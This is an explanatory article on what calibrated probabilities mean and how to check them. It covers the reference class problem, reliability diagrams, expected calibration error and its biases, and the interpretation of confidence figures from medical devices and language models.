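# Checking what a calibrated uncertainty value means, and when a safety threshold can do without it

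## What a calibrated probability or distribution claims about the world

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome instead of predicting a single outcome. Weather services issue such forecasts, doctors quote them as risks, and machine-learning models produce them for things like whether a scan shows disease, tomorrow's temperature, or a robot's possible positions. The predictive distribution is the full set of probabilities that a forecaster or model assigns to the possible values of an outcome before anyone observes it. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, one number is enough, since the chance of no rain is one minus the chance of rain.

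Probabilities are calibrated when they match the frequencies of the outcomes that follow. The everyday version (when a forecaster says 70%, it rains 70% of the time) is roughly right, but it doesn't specify which occasions to count, and most of the trouble with calibrated numbers comes from that ambiguity.

### One forecast, one outcome

A single day's weather can disprove a forecast of 0% or 100%, but not one in between. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain for Tuesday, and Tuesday stays dry. A dry day had a 30% chance if the forecast was exactly right, and a 50% chance if the right figure was 50%. The dry Tuesday therefore favours 50% over 70% by odds of only five to three, which is weak evidence. A wet Tuesday would also have been weak evidence between the two figures.

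The core difficulty, according to Valentin's *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), is that each forecast can usually be compared with only one observation, and even an ideal forecaster will sometimes be far off. The solution is to interpret the probability over many forecasts. Höltgen's *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that a single event either happens or does not, and explains the difference between predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 by the number of events that happen out of a hundred, about 60 in the first case and about 90 in the second. A hundred days begin to provide useful evidence about a 70% forecast of rain. If 70% is right and the days are independent, the number of wet days will fall between 61 and 79 in roughly 95% of such runs, and will be fifty or fewer less than once in ten thousand runs.

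The statistician Philip Dawid set out the standard definition in 1982. Collect all the days on which the forecast was close to some value, say 30%, and find the proportion on which it rained. The forecaster is well calibrated, writes Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, if that long-run proportion is 30% too, and likewise at every other value. In symbols, for every value p that the forecaster uses,

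P(event | forecast = p) = p.

What stands behind the bar is the forecast, and nothing else about the day. A post from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, makes the consequence explicit by writing the left-hand side as an average over all the inputs that receive the same forecast:

P(event | forecast = p) = Σ P(event | conditions) × P(conditions | forecast = p).

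A forecaster can be calibrated while giving the same probability to days with different chances of rain. If conditions make rain 90% likely on half of the days and 50% likely on the other half, a forecaster who announces 70% on all of them is calibrated. The same holds for a medical classifier. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes one that looks for disease in retinal scans. If it is calibrated, eight out of ten scans to which it gives an 80% probability show disease. That figure describes the scans as a group, and the patients in the group may differ a good deal in how likely they are to have the disease.

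In Höltgen's account, calibrated predictions let you work out how many events will occur, but not which ones. That is enough for planning. A clinic that sends 200 patients home, each with a calibrated 5% risk of relapse, can prepare for about ten returns without knowing who will come back. Höltgen proves more generally that if predictions are calibrated within every set of events that carry the same stakes, the expected gains and losses add up to the total actually received.

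Forecasts of measured quantities work in a similar way. Dawid mentions that American forecasters had experimented with statements such as a 75% probability that the day's maximum temperature in Denver would be between 63 and 67 °F. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Intervals issued at 75% are calibrated if their coverage over many days is 75%.

### Calibration, discrimination and sharpness

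Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days, without wet or dry spells that would help predict the weather, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. About thirty of every hundred days are wet, so the forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone choose a dry day. A roofer who needs sixty dry days and uses the forecasts to pick sixty will get rained on about eighteen times, the same as if they had picked at random.

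A colleague with a barometer forecasts a 60% chance of rain on forty of the hundred days, and 24 of them are wet. On the other sixty days the colleague forecasts 10%, and six are wet. These forecasts are also calibrated, but the roofer who works on the 10% days now gets wet six times instead of eighteen. The colleague's forecasts add discrimination, which is how well a score separates the cases where the event happens from the cases where it does not.

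A forecaster can also discriminate between wet and dry days without being calibrated. Suppose a third forecaster reads the same barometer and sorts the days in the same way, but announces 90% where the colleague says 60%, and 40% where the colleague says 10%. These probabilities are badly wrong, since they add up to sixty expected wet days when only thirty occur. A roofer who works on the days with the lower number is no worse off than with the colleague's forecasts, but one who takes the 40% at face value and refuses to work at that risk won't work all season.

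Good calibration does not by itself make forecasts good. Dawid (1982) made this point with a forecaster who always announces the base rate. *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) gives a similar example from the Netherlands, where announcing 50% every day of the year would be approximately calibrated but not very useful.

Sharpness is a third property, which people sometimes confuse with discrimination. It measures how narrow or decisive the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, count a method as sharp if its prediction intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast. A forecaster who tosses a coin each morning to choose between announcing 0% and 100% is maximally sharp but has no discrimination. This is why Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts,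 calibration and sharpness*, recommend making the distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They point out that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, whereas calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the events. Checking calibration therefore requires the outcomes as well as the model's outputs.

### The reading that data cannot test

The strongest claim a forecaster could make by saying 70% is that the chance of rain tomorrow really is 70%, given all the conditions that went into the forecast. More generally, the claim is that the predictive distribution for each input equals the true distribution of the outcome for that input. In Gneiting and colleagues' framework, each outcome is drawn from a distribution G, and the forecaster chooses a distribution F. They call the forecaster ideal if F equals G every time, but note that G is hypothetical in practice.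 Valentin calls the same condition conditional calibration and describes it as untestable from a finite sample.

Suppose a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on 10,000 days, each with a different weather map, and it rains on 7,000 of them. Every day may have had a 70% chance of rain, or rain may have been certain on 7,000 days and impossible on the other 3,000, in a pattern no one could detect from the maps. The calibration equation holds in both cases, and both produce the same kind of record. Telling them apart would require rewinding time and replaying the same day many times, as noted in the ICLR Blogposts piece. In the first case it would rain in about 70% of the replays, while in the second every replay would have the same outcome.

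Grouping similar days is sensible and standard practice, but it changes the claim under test into one about the group. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of Sam, who wants to know the risk of dying in the next twelve months. An estimate based on people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits depends on which characteristics we match. Matching on more of them makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until it contains only Sam, whose outcome is not yet known. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) applies this point to a common argument in the literature on algorithmic fairness, that a score calibrated within each group gives the probability for each member. The paper treats this inference as a familiar fallacy and argues that calibration supports only the claim that scores mean the same thing on average.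 The objection seems right, but group frequencies are still useful, and Dawid calls them extremely helpful in practice.

Researchers also disagree about whether the true probability exists at all. Gneiting and colleagues assume it as a theoretical device. Dawid prefers to regard a forecast of rain as an estimate of the event itself, rain or no rain, and in the later paper denies outright that objective individual risks exist. Höltgen argues that even the odds on a die depend on a choice of what to ignore about the throw. The dispute doesn't change the check, which uses only the pairs of forecast and outcome, wherever the forecasts came from. Gneiting and colleagues call this the prequential principle and credit it to Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). Good forecasting also doesn't seem to require the strongest reading. Grünwald observes that weather forecasters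 are often calibrated and predict well, even though they are quite unlikely to issue the correct conditional distribution for any given set of pressure and temperature readings.

There are two partial exceptions. In some image collections, many people label each picture, so one input does have several outcomes, although the resulting frequencies are still estimates and can depend on how the organisers collected the labels. Simulations are the cleaner exception. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates peer review, covert leaks of confidential information and company defaults, and turns each simulated case into a short memo that reveals only some of the facts that determine the outcome. Because the whole mechanism is known, the exact probability can be computed for every memo; for one sample paper, the chance of acceptance is 0.860. *ProbabilityBench* then measures how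 far a model's probabilities are from the exact ones, case by case, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two match everywhere. A model that reports the overall rate for every memo is calibrated, but its average divergence equals the mutual information between memo and outcome, which is all the information about the outcome that the memo contained and the model ignored. This measurement isn't possible for real papers or companies, because their exact probabilities are unknown.

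### Weaker readings that data can test

The remaining claims are weaker, and Dawid orders them by strength. The weakest requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of wet days. The next is the equation above, which requires a match within each forecast value. If wet and dry days strictly alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% passes both tests, and so does one who always says 0% or 100% and is always right. But the first forecaster fails if we check only every second day, starting with a wet one, because the average forecast is still 50% and it rains every time. A stronger claim requires a match on any subset of days that the forecaster's own information could pick out, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

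In every test, whoever picks the subset must not know the outcomes under test. Otherwise they could select only the dry days and make any forecaster fail. Under this restriction, the 1982 paper proves that forecasters whose probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability, and who learn each outcome before the next forecast, must be certain that they will pass every such test in the long run. The tests therefore require only what these forecasters have already committed themselves to. It also follows that two forecasters who use the same information and pass all of the tests must end up giving practically the same numbers. This is the closest that outcomes come to determining individual probabilities, but it is not very close, because the agreement arrives only in the limit, any finite number of the forecasts could be changed without failing, and a forecaster with more information would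 arrive at different numbers.

Real checks use a finite number of outcomes, and strictly, no finite run constrains a long-run proportion. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane therefore asked what finite run should persuade anyone that forecasts are miscalibrated. Dawid's answer is close to ordinary hypothesis testing. The forecasts are in doubt if a long record shows something they gave a probability near zero.

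For whole distributions, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call a forecast auto-calibrated if, among all cases with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is the strongest condition that refers only to forecasts and outcomes. For yes-or-no events, it is the calibration equation, and many weaker notions are equivalent to it. With more possible outcomes, it is very hard to check, and easier checks can pass forecasts that get some of the probabilities wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the forecast gives three classes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, but their true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. A check of only the class with the highest forecast probability would pass this forecast, because that class does occur 40% of the time, even though the second class is the most likely.

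Calibration checks can also pass poor forecasts of measured quantities. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with variance 1 around a centre that moved from step to step. The ideal forecaster knew the centre. A climatological forecaster, the counterpart of the base-rate forecaster, issued the same distribution every time, with variance 2, and two others added distortions. All four passed the standard check, a flat histogram of the probability integral transform (the predicted probability of a value no larger than the one observed). The ideal forecaster's 95% intervals are 3.9 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are 5.5. This difference in sharpness favours the ideal forecaster only because both are calibrated. Valentin also warns that a model can look fine on average because its errors cancel, when it is overconfident where it reports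 little uncertainty and too cautious where it reports a lot.

### Scores that only meet a limit

All of these readings depend on someone adding up the numbers, weighing them against a possible loss, or planning around an interval. Many safety mechanisms only check whether a number passes a limit. For example, a monitor on a pump computes a score between 0 and 1 and shuts the pump down when the score passes 0.8. It does nothing below that limit, and it treats 0.81 and 0.99 alike. Like the roofer who works on the days with the lower number, the monitor uses only whether one number is higher than another.

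Interpretive validation tests whether an uncertainty value is correct under its stated interpretation. It requires labelled outcomes, time and some statistical care. One reason to do it for the pump monitor is that whoever chose the threshold of 0.8 may have done so because it looked like a probability. If the engineer responsible for the pump only needs to know how well the monitor detects faults, counting misses and false alarms may be enough.

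## Settling what the number refers to before testing it

A score of 0.8 from the pump monitor might be the chance that the pump is faulty now, the chance that it will fail within a week, or a measure of how unusual the vibration is. An engineer would need different records to check the first two, and could not check the third as a probability. So the first task is to write the claim in a form that outcomes could contradict. This requires specifying the event, the population of cases, the period, and who decides whether the event happened, most of which is unspecified even for very familiar numbers.

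### What people think a 30% chance of rain means

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues paid 750 people in public places in five cities to answer questions about a weather forecast (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). The cities differed in how long the public had been seeing rain probabilities in forecasts. New York's mass media had carried them since 1965, Amsterdam's since 1975 and Berlin's since the late 1980s. In Milan they appeared only on the internet, and in Athens the mass media did not report them. Participants imagined a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and picked the best and worst of three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.

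When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the 103 New Yorkers chose that reading, but only a fifth to a third of the people in each European city did. The Europeans most often thought it would rain for 30% of the time, and they rejected the days reading more often than either of the others. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people said that three meteorologists in ten expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose the days reading (a correlation of 0.2), so exposure alone doesn't seem to improve understanding much.

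The exact percentages probably depend on the options offered. When the meteorologist Allan Murphy and colleagues put a similar question to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, in 1980, only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the area reading. Most (56%) chose rain somewhere in the forecast area, while 39% chose the right answer, rain at any one point in the area. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the Oregon sample, which was mostly students, or to the longer wording of the time and area options.

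The confusion in Oregon matters for anyone checking a forecast. Suppose an area with ten rain gauges gets mostly scattered showers. Each gauge records rain on 30 days out of 100, but on 60 of those 100 days at least one gauge records rain. A forecaster who announces 30% every day is calibrated for any single gauge, but that figure is far too low for rain somewhere in the area. Someone also has to decide how much water counts as rain. Höltgen points out that such choices involve value judgements, and treats them as separate from the choice of forecasting method.

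Misreading the forecast had little effect on when people would take an umbrella. On average, those who chose the days reading would take one at a 56% chance of rain, against 54% for the time reading and 51% for the region reading. Misreading a probability can matter more in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many of the patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

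### From "90% confident" to a claim that can fail

Suppose a smartwatch displays the message "atrial fibrillation detected, 90% confident". The watch infers this irregular heart rhythm, which raises the risk of stroke, by photoplethysmography: it shines light on the skin and measures how the blood volume changes with each heartbeat. No set of outcomes could show that the message, as worded, is wrong.

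The first step is to define the event the number refers to. The message might mean that the wearer's heart was fibrillating during the last few minutes, or that the wearer has the condition at all. These differ a lot, because a person with the condition can have many hours of normal rhythm. Suppose the manufacturer defines the event as at least 30 seconds of atrial fibrillation within a five-minute recording.

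Somebody must then judge whether that happened. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) report in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* that there are no guidelines for reading irregular rhythms from the light signal itself, so researchers use alternatives such as a simultaneous electrocardiogram. They also warn that existing datasets are either too small or may contain wrong labels because software labelled them instead of experts. If the watch is right about 90 of every 100 alerts, but the labelling software misses one real episode in ten, only 81 alerts will count as correct, and the labelling errors will make the watch look overconfident.

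The population can change the answer far more. Say the watch raises an alert for 90% of recordings that contain atrial fibrillation and for 5% of those that don't. In a heart clinic where a third of recordings contain it, 300 recordings produce 90 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so "90% confident" is right. Among people at home, where perhaps 2% of recordings contain it, 10,000 recordings produce 180 correct alerts and 490 false ones. Only 27% of these alerts are correct, although the watch alerts at the same 90% and 5% rates in both groups.

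The watch's accuracy also depends on whether the test counts alerts or wearers. Suppose that 80 of 100 alerts come from one wearer whose heart fibrillates all the time, and the other 20 come from 20 different wearers, with ten of those alerts correct. Then 90% of the alerts are correct, but the watch is right about only 11 of the 21 wearers. A test that counted alerts would mislead a cardiologist deciding which wearers to call in.

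With these choices made, the message becomes something like this:

> Of the five-minute recordings to which the watch gives a confidence of about 90%, about 90% contain at least 30 seconds of atrial fibrillation. The recordings are made at home over six months by wearers aged 65 or over. Two cardiologists judge whether each recording meets the 30-second threshold by reading a simultaneous electrocardiogram, without seeing the watch's output.

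This wording is clumsy, and it still doesn't specify how far the share can be from 90% before the claim fails. But records could now contradict the claim, or show that it doesn't apply, for example to a younger wearer or to a loose watch whose recording the manufacturer left out of the test.

Intervals need the same treatment. Harris and colleagues describe a clinician who gives a drug if a measurement exceeds a limit, and sees a 95% interval entirely above that limit. If the interval's true probability is only 80%, the clinician is overconfident. For blood pressure, one would also have to state whether the interval is for a single cuff reading or the day's average. Single readings vary more, so an interval that contains the average 95% of the time will usually contain a single reading less often.

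### Scores that are not yet probabilities

Some uncertainty values cannot go through this process directly, because they aren't probabilities of anything that a person could observe. The softmax score looks most like one. Most neural-network classifiers end with a formula that turns the raw scores z for the classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The formula does this to any scores. With two classes and raw scores of 2.2 and 0, it gives 90% and 10%. Doubling both scores leaves the predicted class unchanged but turns the 90% into 98.8%, and halving them turns it into 75%. Whether the result matches a frequency therefore depends on the scale of the raw scores, which training may not get right. Höltgen notes that very large modern models in particular tend to need explicit correction after training. To test the score, an engineer has to name the event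 it refers to (usually that the chosen class is correct) and then compare the score with outcomes. If only 80% of the cases scored near 90% turn out to be correct, the engineer can map 90% to 80%, and should test the new number on outcomes not used for the correction.

Entropy summarises how evenly a predictive distribution is spread over the classes. In bits, it is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

which gives 0.47 for probabilities of 90% and 10%. It also gives 0.47 for 10% and 90%, so the number alone doesn't even identify the favoured class. Nothing in the world happens 0.47 bits of the time. One can test the probabilities that went into the formula, or collect labelled cases with similar entropy and find how often the classifier was wrong about them. The second approach produces a new claim, for example that the classifier gets 12% of cases wrong when the entropy is between 0.4 and 0.5 bits, and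 further outcomes can contradict that.

Variance across an ensemble (a set of models trained for the same task) measures how much the models disagree. Suppose five models estimate a patient's systolic blood pressure at 118, 120, 121, 122 and 124 mmHg. Their mean is 121 and their variance is 4, a standard deviation of 2. If all five learned from a cuff that reads 10 mmHg too low, their estimates would still agree closely but would all be too low. Testing the variance requires an assumption about how it relates to the error. One could assume that the next correct reading comes from a normal distribution centred on 121 with a standard deviation of 2, which gives a 95% interval from about 117 to 125. If too few readings fall inside such intervals, the assumption was wrong, and an engineer can widen the intervals by a factor estimated from outcomes.

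### One patient, several frequencies

Even when a claim about a population is precise, a patient may wonder whether it is the right population for them. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. If so, the top of a range for a large group was given as one person's risk, without the age limit.

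This is the reference class problem again, and more data of the same kind doesn't solve it. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be how often he fails other exams, or how often other students fail statistics. Both rates are sensible, but they will usually differ, and neither uses everything one might know about Karl and the exam.

Two perfectly calibrated prediction models can disagree for the same reason. In the invented example below, 1,000 patients fall into four equal groups. One model uses only their age, and the other uses only whether they smoke.

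| Group of 250 patients | Share who fall ill | Age model | Smoking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older smokers | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Older non-smokers | 20% | 30% | 11% |
| Younger smokers | 10% | 6% | 25% |
| Younger non-smokers | 2% | 6% | 11% |

Of the 500 older patients, 150 fall ill, matching the age model's 30%, and of the 500 non-smokers, 55 fall ill, matching the smoking model's 11%. Every number passes the calibration check, yet the age model gives an older non-smoker a 30% risk and the smoking model gives the same person 11%. This also happens in practice. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) says it is well documented that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks, and criticizes the medical literature for not considering that patients may have no unique risk.

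Knowing both age and smoking status is better than knowing only one. For older patients, the risks based on both, 40% and 20%, average to the age model's 30%. Dawid shows that, in the long run, this relation holds in general between valid forecasts based on less information and valid forecasts based on more. He advises using the more detailed information where it is available, but warns that detailed forecasts are harder to get right. He suggests that it may be worth giving up some detail for reliability in court, and that a statute could list the characteristics a risk assessment should use.

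Some philosophers prefer to treat a medical probability as a degree of belief about the individual patient. Jonathan Fuller argues that this avoids important problems, but Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller has misidentified the issue and so hasn't solved it. Alan Hájek also argues that people who reason from degrees of belief still face the reference class problem, because a similar problem arises when they choose their starting beliefs.

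### What outcomes can still settle

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, give up on recovering each person's true probability. They ask instead whether anyone could tell the model's picture of the world from the real one by looking at outcomes. Imagine a medical board auditing a model that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patient files with real outcomes, or the same kind of files with simulated outcomes, so that a patient to whom the model gives 70% survives in the simulation with a probability of 70%. A test A reads a file and answers yes or no. The model passes if, for every test in an agreed collection,

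|P(A answers yes on a real file) − P(A answers yes on a simulated file)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance.

Suppose the model gives every patient a 50% chance of survival, but half of the patients have early-stage cancer and an 80% survival rate, while the other half have late-stage cancer and a 20% rate. The model is calibrated. But a test that returns yes only when a patient has early-stage cancer and survives will return yes on 40% of the real files and 25% of the simulated ones, so the model fails at any tolerance below 15 percentage points. If no feasible test could distinguish the two groups, no one could demand a better model than one that gives everyone 50%.

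How much the board can detect depends on what it can access. It might see only the files, or also the model's prediction for each patient in them. It might also be able to query the model about other patients, or read its code. If the board sees the predictions, passing its tests is roughly equivalent to being calibrated within every subgroup that the tests can pick out. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing is harder when the board can query the model or read its code, and they take this as a scientific reason to let auditors query a risk model instead of giving them only its past predictions.

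Several models can pass such tests and still give the same patient different probabilities. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that this disagreement is useful. If two models differ substantially on many cases, one can group the cases where the first model's probability is clearly higher and those where it is clearly lower. At least one of these groups is large, and the models predict different averages for it. At least one model must be wrong about that average, and the group's actual outcomes can be used to check both predictions.

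Their procedure, Reconcile, finds the largest such error, weighted by group size, shifts the wrong model's predictions for that group by the amount of the error, and repeats. Each correction lowers the model's Brier score (the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) by the group's share of the population times the square of the shift, so the process must stop soon.

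If a gap of more than 10 points counts as a disagreement, the two models in the table disagree about older non-smokers and younger smokers. The largest error is the smoking model's 25% for younger smokers, of whom 10% fall ill, so the procedure lowers that number to 10%. Next it lowers the age model's 30% for older non-smokers to 20%. The models now differ by at most nine points for everyone, so the procedure stops.

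Both models are more accurate than before, but they give older smokers risks of 30% and 25%, when 40% of older smokers fall ill. Roth and colleagues say explicitly that their method guarantees agreement, not truth. Neither model is calibrated any longer, because the age model's 30% and the smoking model's 25% now go only to older smokers. Anyone who reconciles two models this way should check their calibration again. The same paper mentions an alternative, which is to group cases by the pair of numbers that the models give. In this example, that would recover all four frequencies in the table.

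Reconciling two models also requires outcomes that neither has trained on. The number that suffices grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²), where α is the share of cases on which the models may still disagree and ε is the gap that counts as disagreement. For α = 5%, that is about 400 times the number needed to measure the outcome's frequency in one group containing 5% of cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a worst-case guarantee, and reconciling looks easier in practice. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure on pairs of models for five standard datasets, including criminal reoffending and credit risk. They report that it converged quickly and left the models' predictions almost identical.

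This may not reassure a person among the last few per cent, on whom the models still disagree. Roth and colleagues call this person Kasey, and concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They suggest that, because such people are few, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours them.

### What a language model's confidence is about

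Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the history of a bridge, and the reply contains ten factual statements followed by "90% confident". The figure might apply to each statement or to the whole reply. If each statement has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole reply has only about a 35% chance of being error-free. An evaluator who grades whole replies would then find severe overconfidence, even though the figure is accurate for each statement.

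Software can also calculate a confidence without asking the model for one. It might ask the question ten times and find that nine replies give 1932 as the opening year. That 90% measures the model's consistency, and a model can repeat the same wrong year every time. Or the software might multiply the probabilities that the model assigned to each successive piece of text. The result is the probability of that exact wording, which can be small for a correct answer because there are many ways to phrase it. Like entropy, both numbers need to be compared with marked answers before anyone can read them as the chance that an answer is right.

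If the claim is about answers of this kind, the reference class problem comes back. A model might be right on 90% of all the questions where it states 90% confidence, but on only 60% of those about bridges. A user asking about a bridge would want the second figure, but the developer may have measured only the first. Both figures also depend on the marking rule, such as whether "the early 1930s" counts as a correct answer.

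*ProbabilityBench*, the 2026 test built on simulated cases, avoids most of these ambiguities by asking about a defined event. If a model answers 86%, the number is its estimate of the probability that the simulated reviewers accept a paper, given the facts in its memo, not its confidence in its own wording. If the model adds that it is 60% sure of that estimate, in the simulation this could mean, for instance, that the exact probability has a 60% chance of lying within five points of 86%. At a real conference, the decision to accept or reject the paper could not show whether the estimate was that close to an exact probability.

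Dawid criticises researchers who made a similar mistake with playing cards. For a player with a 75% chance of winning each deal, they calculated a 95% confidence interval of 66–82% for the success rate over 100 deals. They then applied the same formula to a single deal and got 12–99%. But the success rate on a single deal can only be 0 or 100%, so that interval doesn't usefully describe anything. A language model's second number has the same problem until someone ties it to a group, such as all the papers the model gives about 86%, and asks how far the group's acceptance rate is from 86%.

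## Checking probabilities of yes-or-no events

Once someone has settled the event, the population and the rule for judging outcomes, the check is mostly counting. Suppose a hospital model gives each patient who leaves a ward a probability of returning within 30 days. For simplicity, it uses only five different probabilities. An analyst records the forecasts for 500 patients who were not in the model's training data, and notes after 30 days who came back. The analyst then groups the patients by forecast and compares how many returned in each group with how many the forecast implied.

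| Forecast | Patients | Expected to return | Returned | Observed frequency | 95% range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 24 | 12% | 12–29 |
| 30% | 120 | 36 | 36 | 30% | 26–46 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 36 | 45% | 31–49 |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 36 | 60% | 35–49 |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 28 | 70% | 32–39 |

The last column shows how much the counts could vary by chance alone. If 70% is the right figure for 60 independent patients, there is at least a 95% chance that between 35 and 49 of them will return, so the 36 who did are compatible with it, despite the ten-point gap. With five groups, the chance that at least one falls outside its range can be as high as 23% even for a perfectly calibrated model, so a narrow miss in one group would prove little. The 90% group missed by much more than that. If its forecast were right, the chance of 28 or fewer of the 40 patients returning would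 be only about four in ten thousand.

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical one. Calibrated forecasts lie close to the diagonal. Here the points fall further below it as the forecasts rise, so the model overestimates high risks. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, distinguish two ways to draw the sampling error. Consistency bands surround the diagonal and show where the points would fall if the model were calibrated; at a forecast of 90%, the band runs from 80% to 97.5%. Confidence bands surround the observed points and show where the true frequency plausibly lies, which for the same group is roughly 55% to 82%. An analyst needs consistency bands to judge whether the data are inconsistent with calibration, and confidence bands to judge how large the error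 might be. Both usually assume independent cases, so they will be too narrow if the same few patients leave the ward and return many times.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |average forecast − observed frequency|.

For the hospital, the gaps are 2, 0, 5, 10 and 20 percentage points, and the ECE is 4.4 points. Patients with a 90% forecast contribute only 1.6 of those 4.4 points, because there are few of them. A low ECE can therefore hide a large error in the highest forecasts, which may be the ones that doctors act on. The ECE also doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

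### Why the plain estimate misleads

Most models give continuous scores, so almost every case has its own forecast and the analyst has to sort the forecasts into bins. The choice of bins can greatly change the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams were drastically different. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, warn that this freedom lets analysts fudge the result, on purpose or by accident, which is especially awkward if a regulator relies on the result.

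Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide bin. Suppose half the cases in a 60–70% bin have a forecast of 62% and a true frequency of 52%, and the other half have a forecast of 68% and a true frequency of 78%. Every forecast is wrong by ten points, but the average forecast and the average frequency are both 65%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

Narrow bins can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated because each bin contains few patients. Even if the hospital's model were perfectly calibrated, the observed frequencies would differ from the forecasts by chance, and these differences can't cancel out because the ECE averages their absolute values. On 500 patients grouped as in the table, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about three points, not far below the 4.4 that the analyst measured. On 50 patients in the same proportions, with between four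 and twenty in each group, the average would be nearly ten points. With one patient per group, a forecaster who correctly gives everyone a 50% chance would always have an ECE of 50 points, because the observed return rate in each group would be either 0% or 100%.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate this bias for the squared ECE, which averages the squared gaps instead of the absolute ones. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst sorts n cases into K equal bins, the estimate averages about K/(6n) when there are many cases per bin. For 1,000 cases and 10 bins that is 0.0017, or a typical gap of four percentage points. For 100 bins it is 0.017, or 13 points. More data doesn't reduce the bias if the analyst also narrows the bins so that each still contains only a few cases. The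 estimate then stops falling at a level that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call a noise floor.

No choice of bins solves the problem completely. In the earlier rain example, outcomes couldn't reveal the chance of rain for each weather map. If no forecast value ever repeats, outcomes can't even show whether the calibration equation holds. For example, if a model's forecasts are all close to 50% and every case really has a 50% chance, the true ECE is about zero. If each exact forecast value instead always goes with the same outcome, in a pattern that no one could spot, the true ECE is about 50 points, but the records look the same.

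Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier theorem to state the limit precisely. If the forecasts can take any value in some interval around 50%, then for every method of estimating the squared ECE there is a possible situation in which its average answer is off by at least 0.125, however many cases it uses. An analyst can get around this by assuming something about how the true frequency varies with the forecast, for instance that it changes gradually, or by restricting the model. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that the ECE can be tested if the model gives only a limited number of different probabilities, as the hospital's does.

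### Alternatives to fixed bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the data to choose the bins, assuming that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. Their method, CORP, sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each case as its own group. It then merges neighbouring groups wherever the frequency falls from one to the next, until it no longer falls anywhere. For example, if eight cases in order of rising forecast have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the third and fourth merge into a group with a frequency of one half, the next three merge into a group with a frequency of two thirds, and the others stay as they are. For the European weather centre's forecasts at Niamey, CORP gave a rain frequency of 12.5% for all forecasts between 17% and 38%, and 48% for all forecasts between 40% and 81%.

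CORP has no settings to choose, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same diagram. In simulations it also estimated the true frequencies more accurately than every binning rule that Dimitriadis and colleagues tried. But it cannot show a true frequency that falls as the forecast rises. Its measure of miscalibration can't be negative, so in small samples chance pushes it above zero even when the forecasts are calibrated. The CORP diagram therefore needs bands as much as the binned diagram did.

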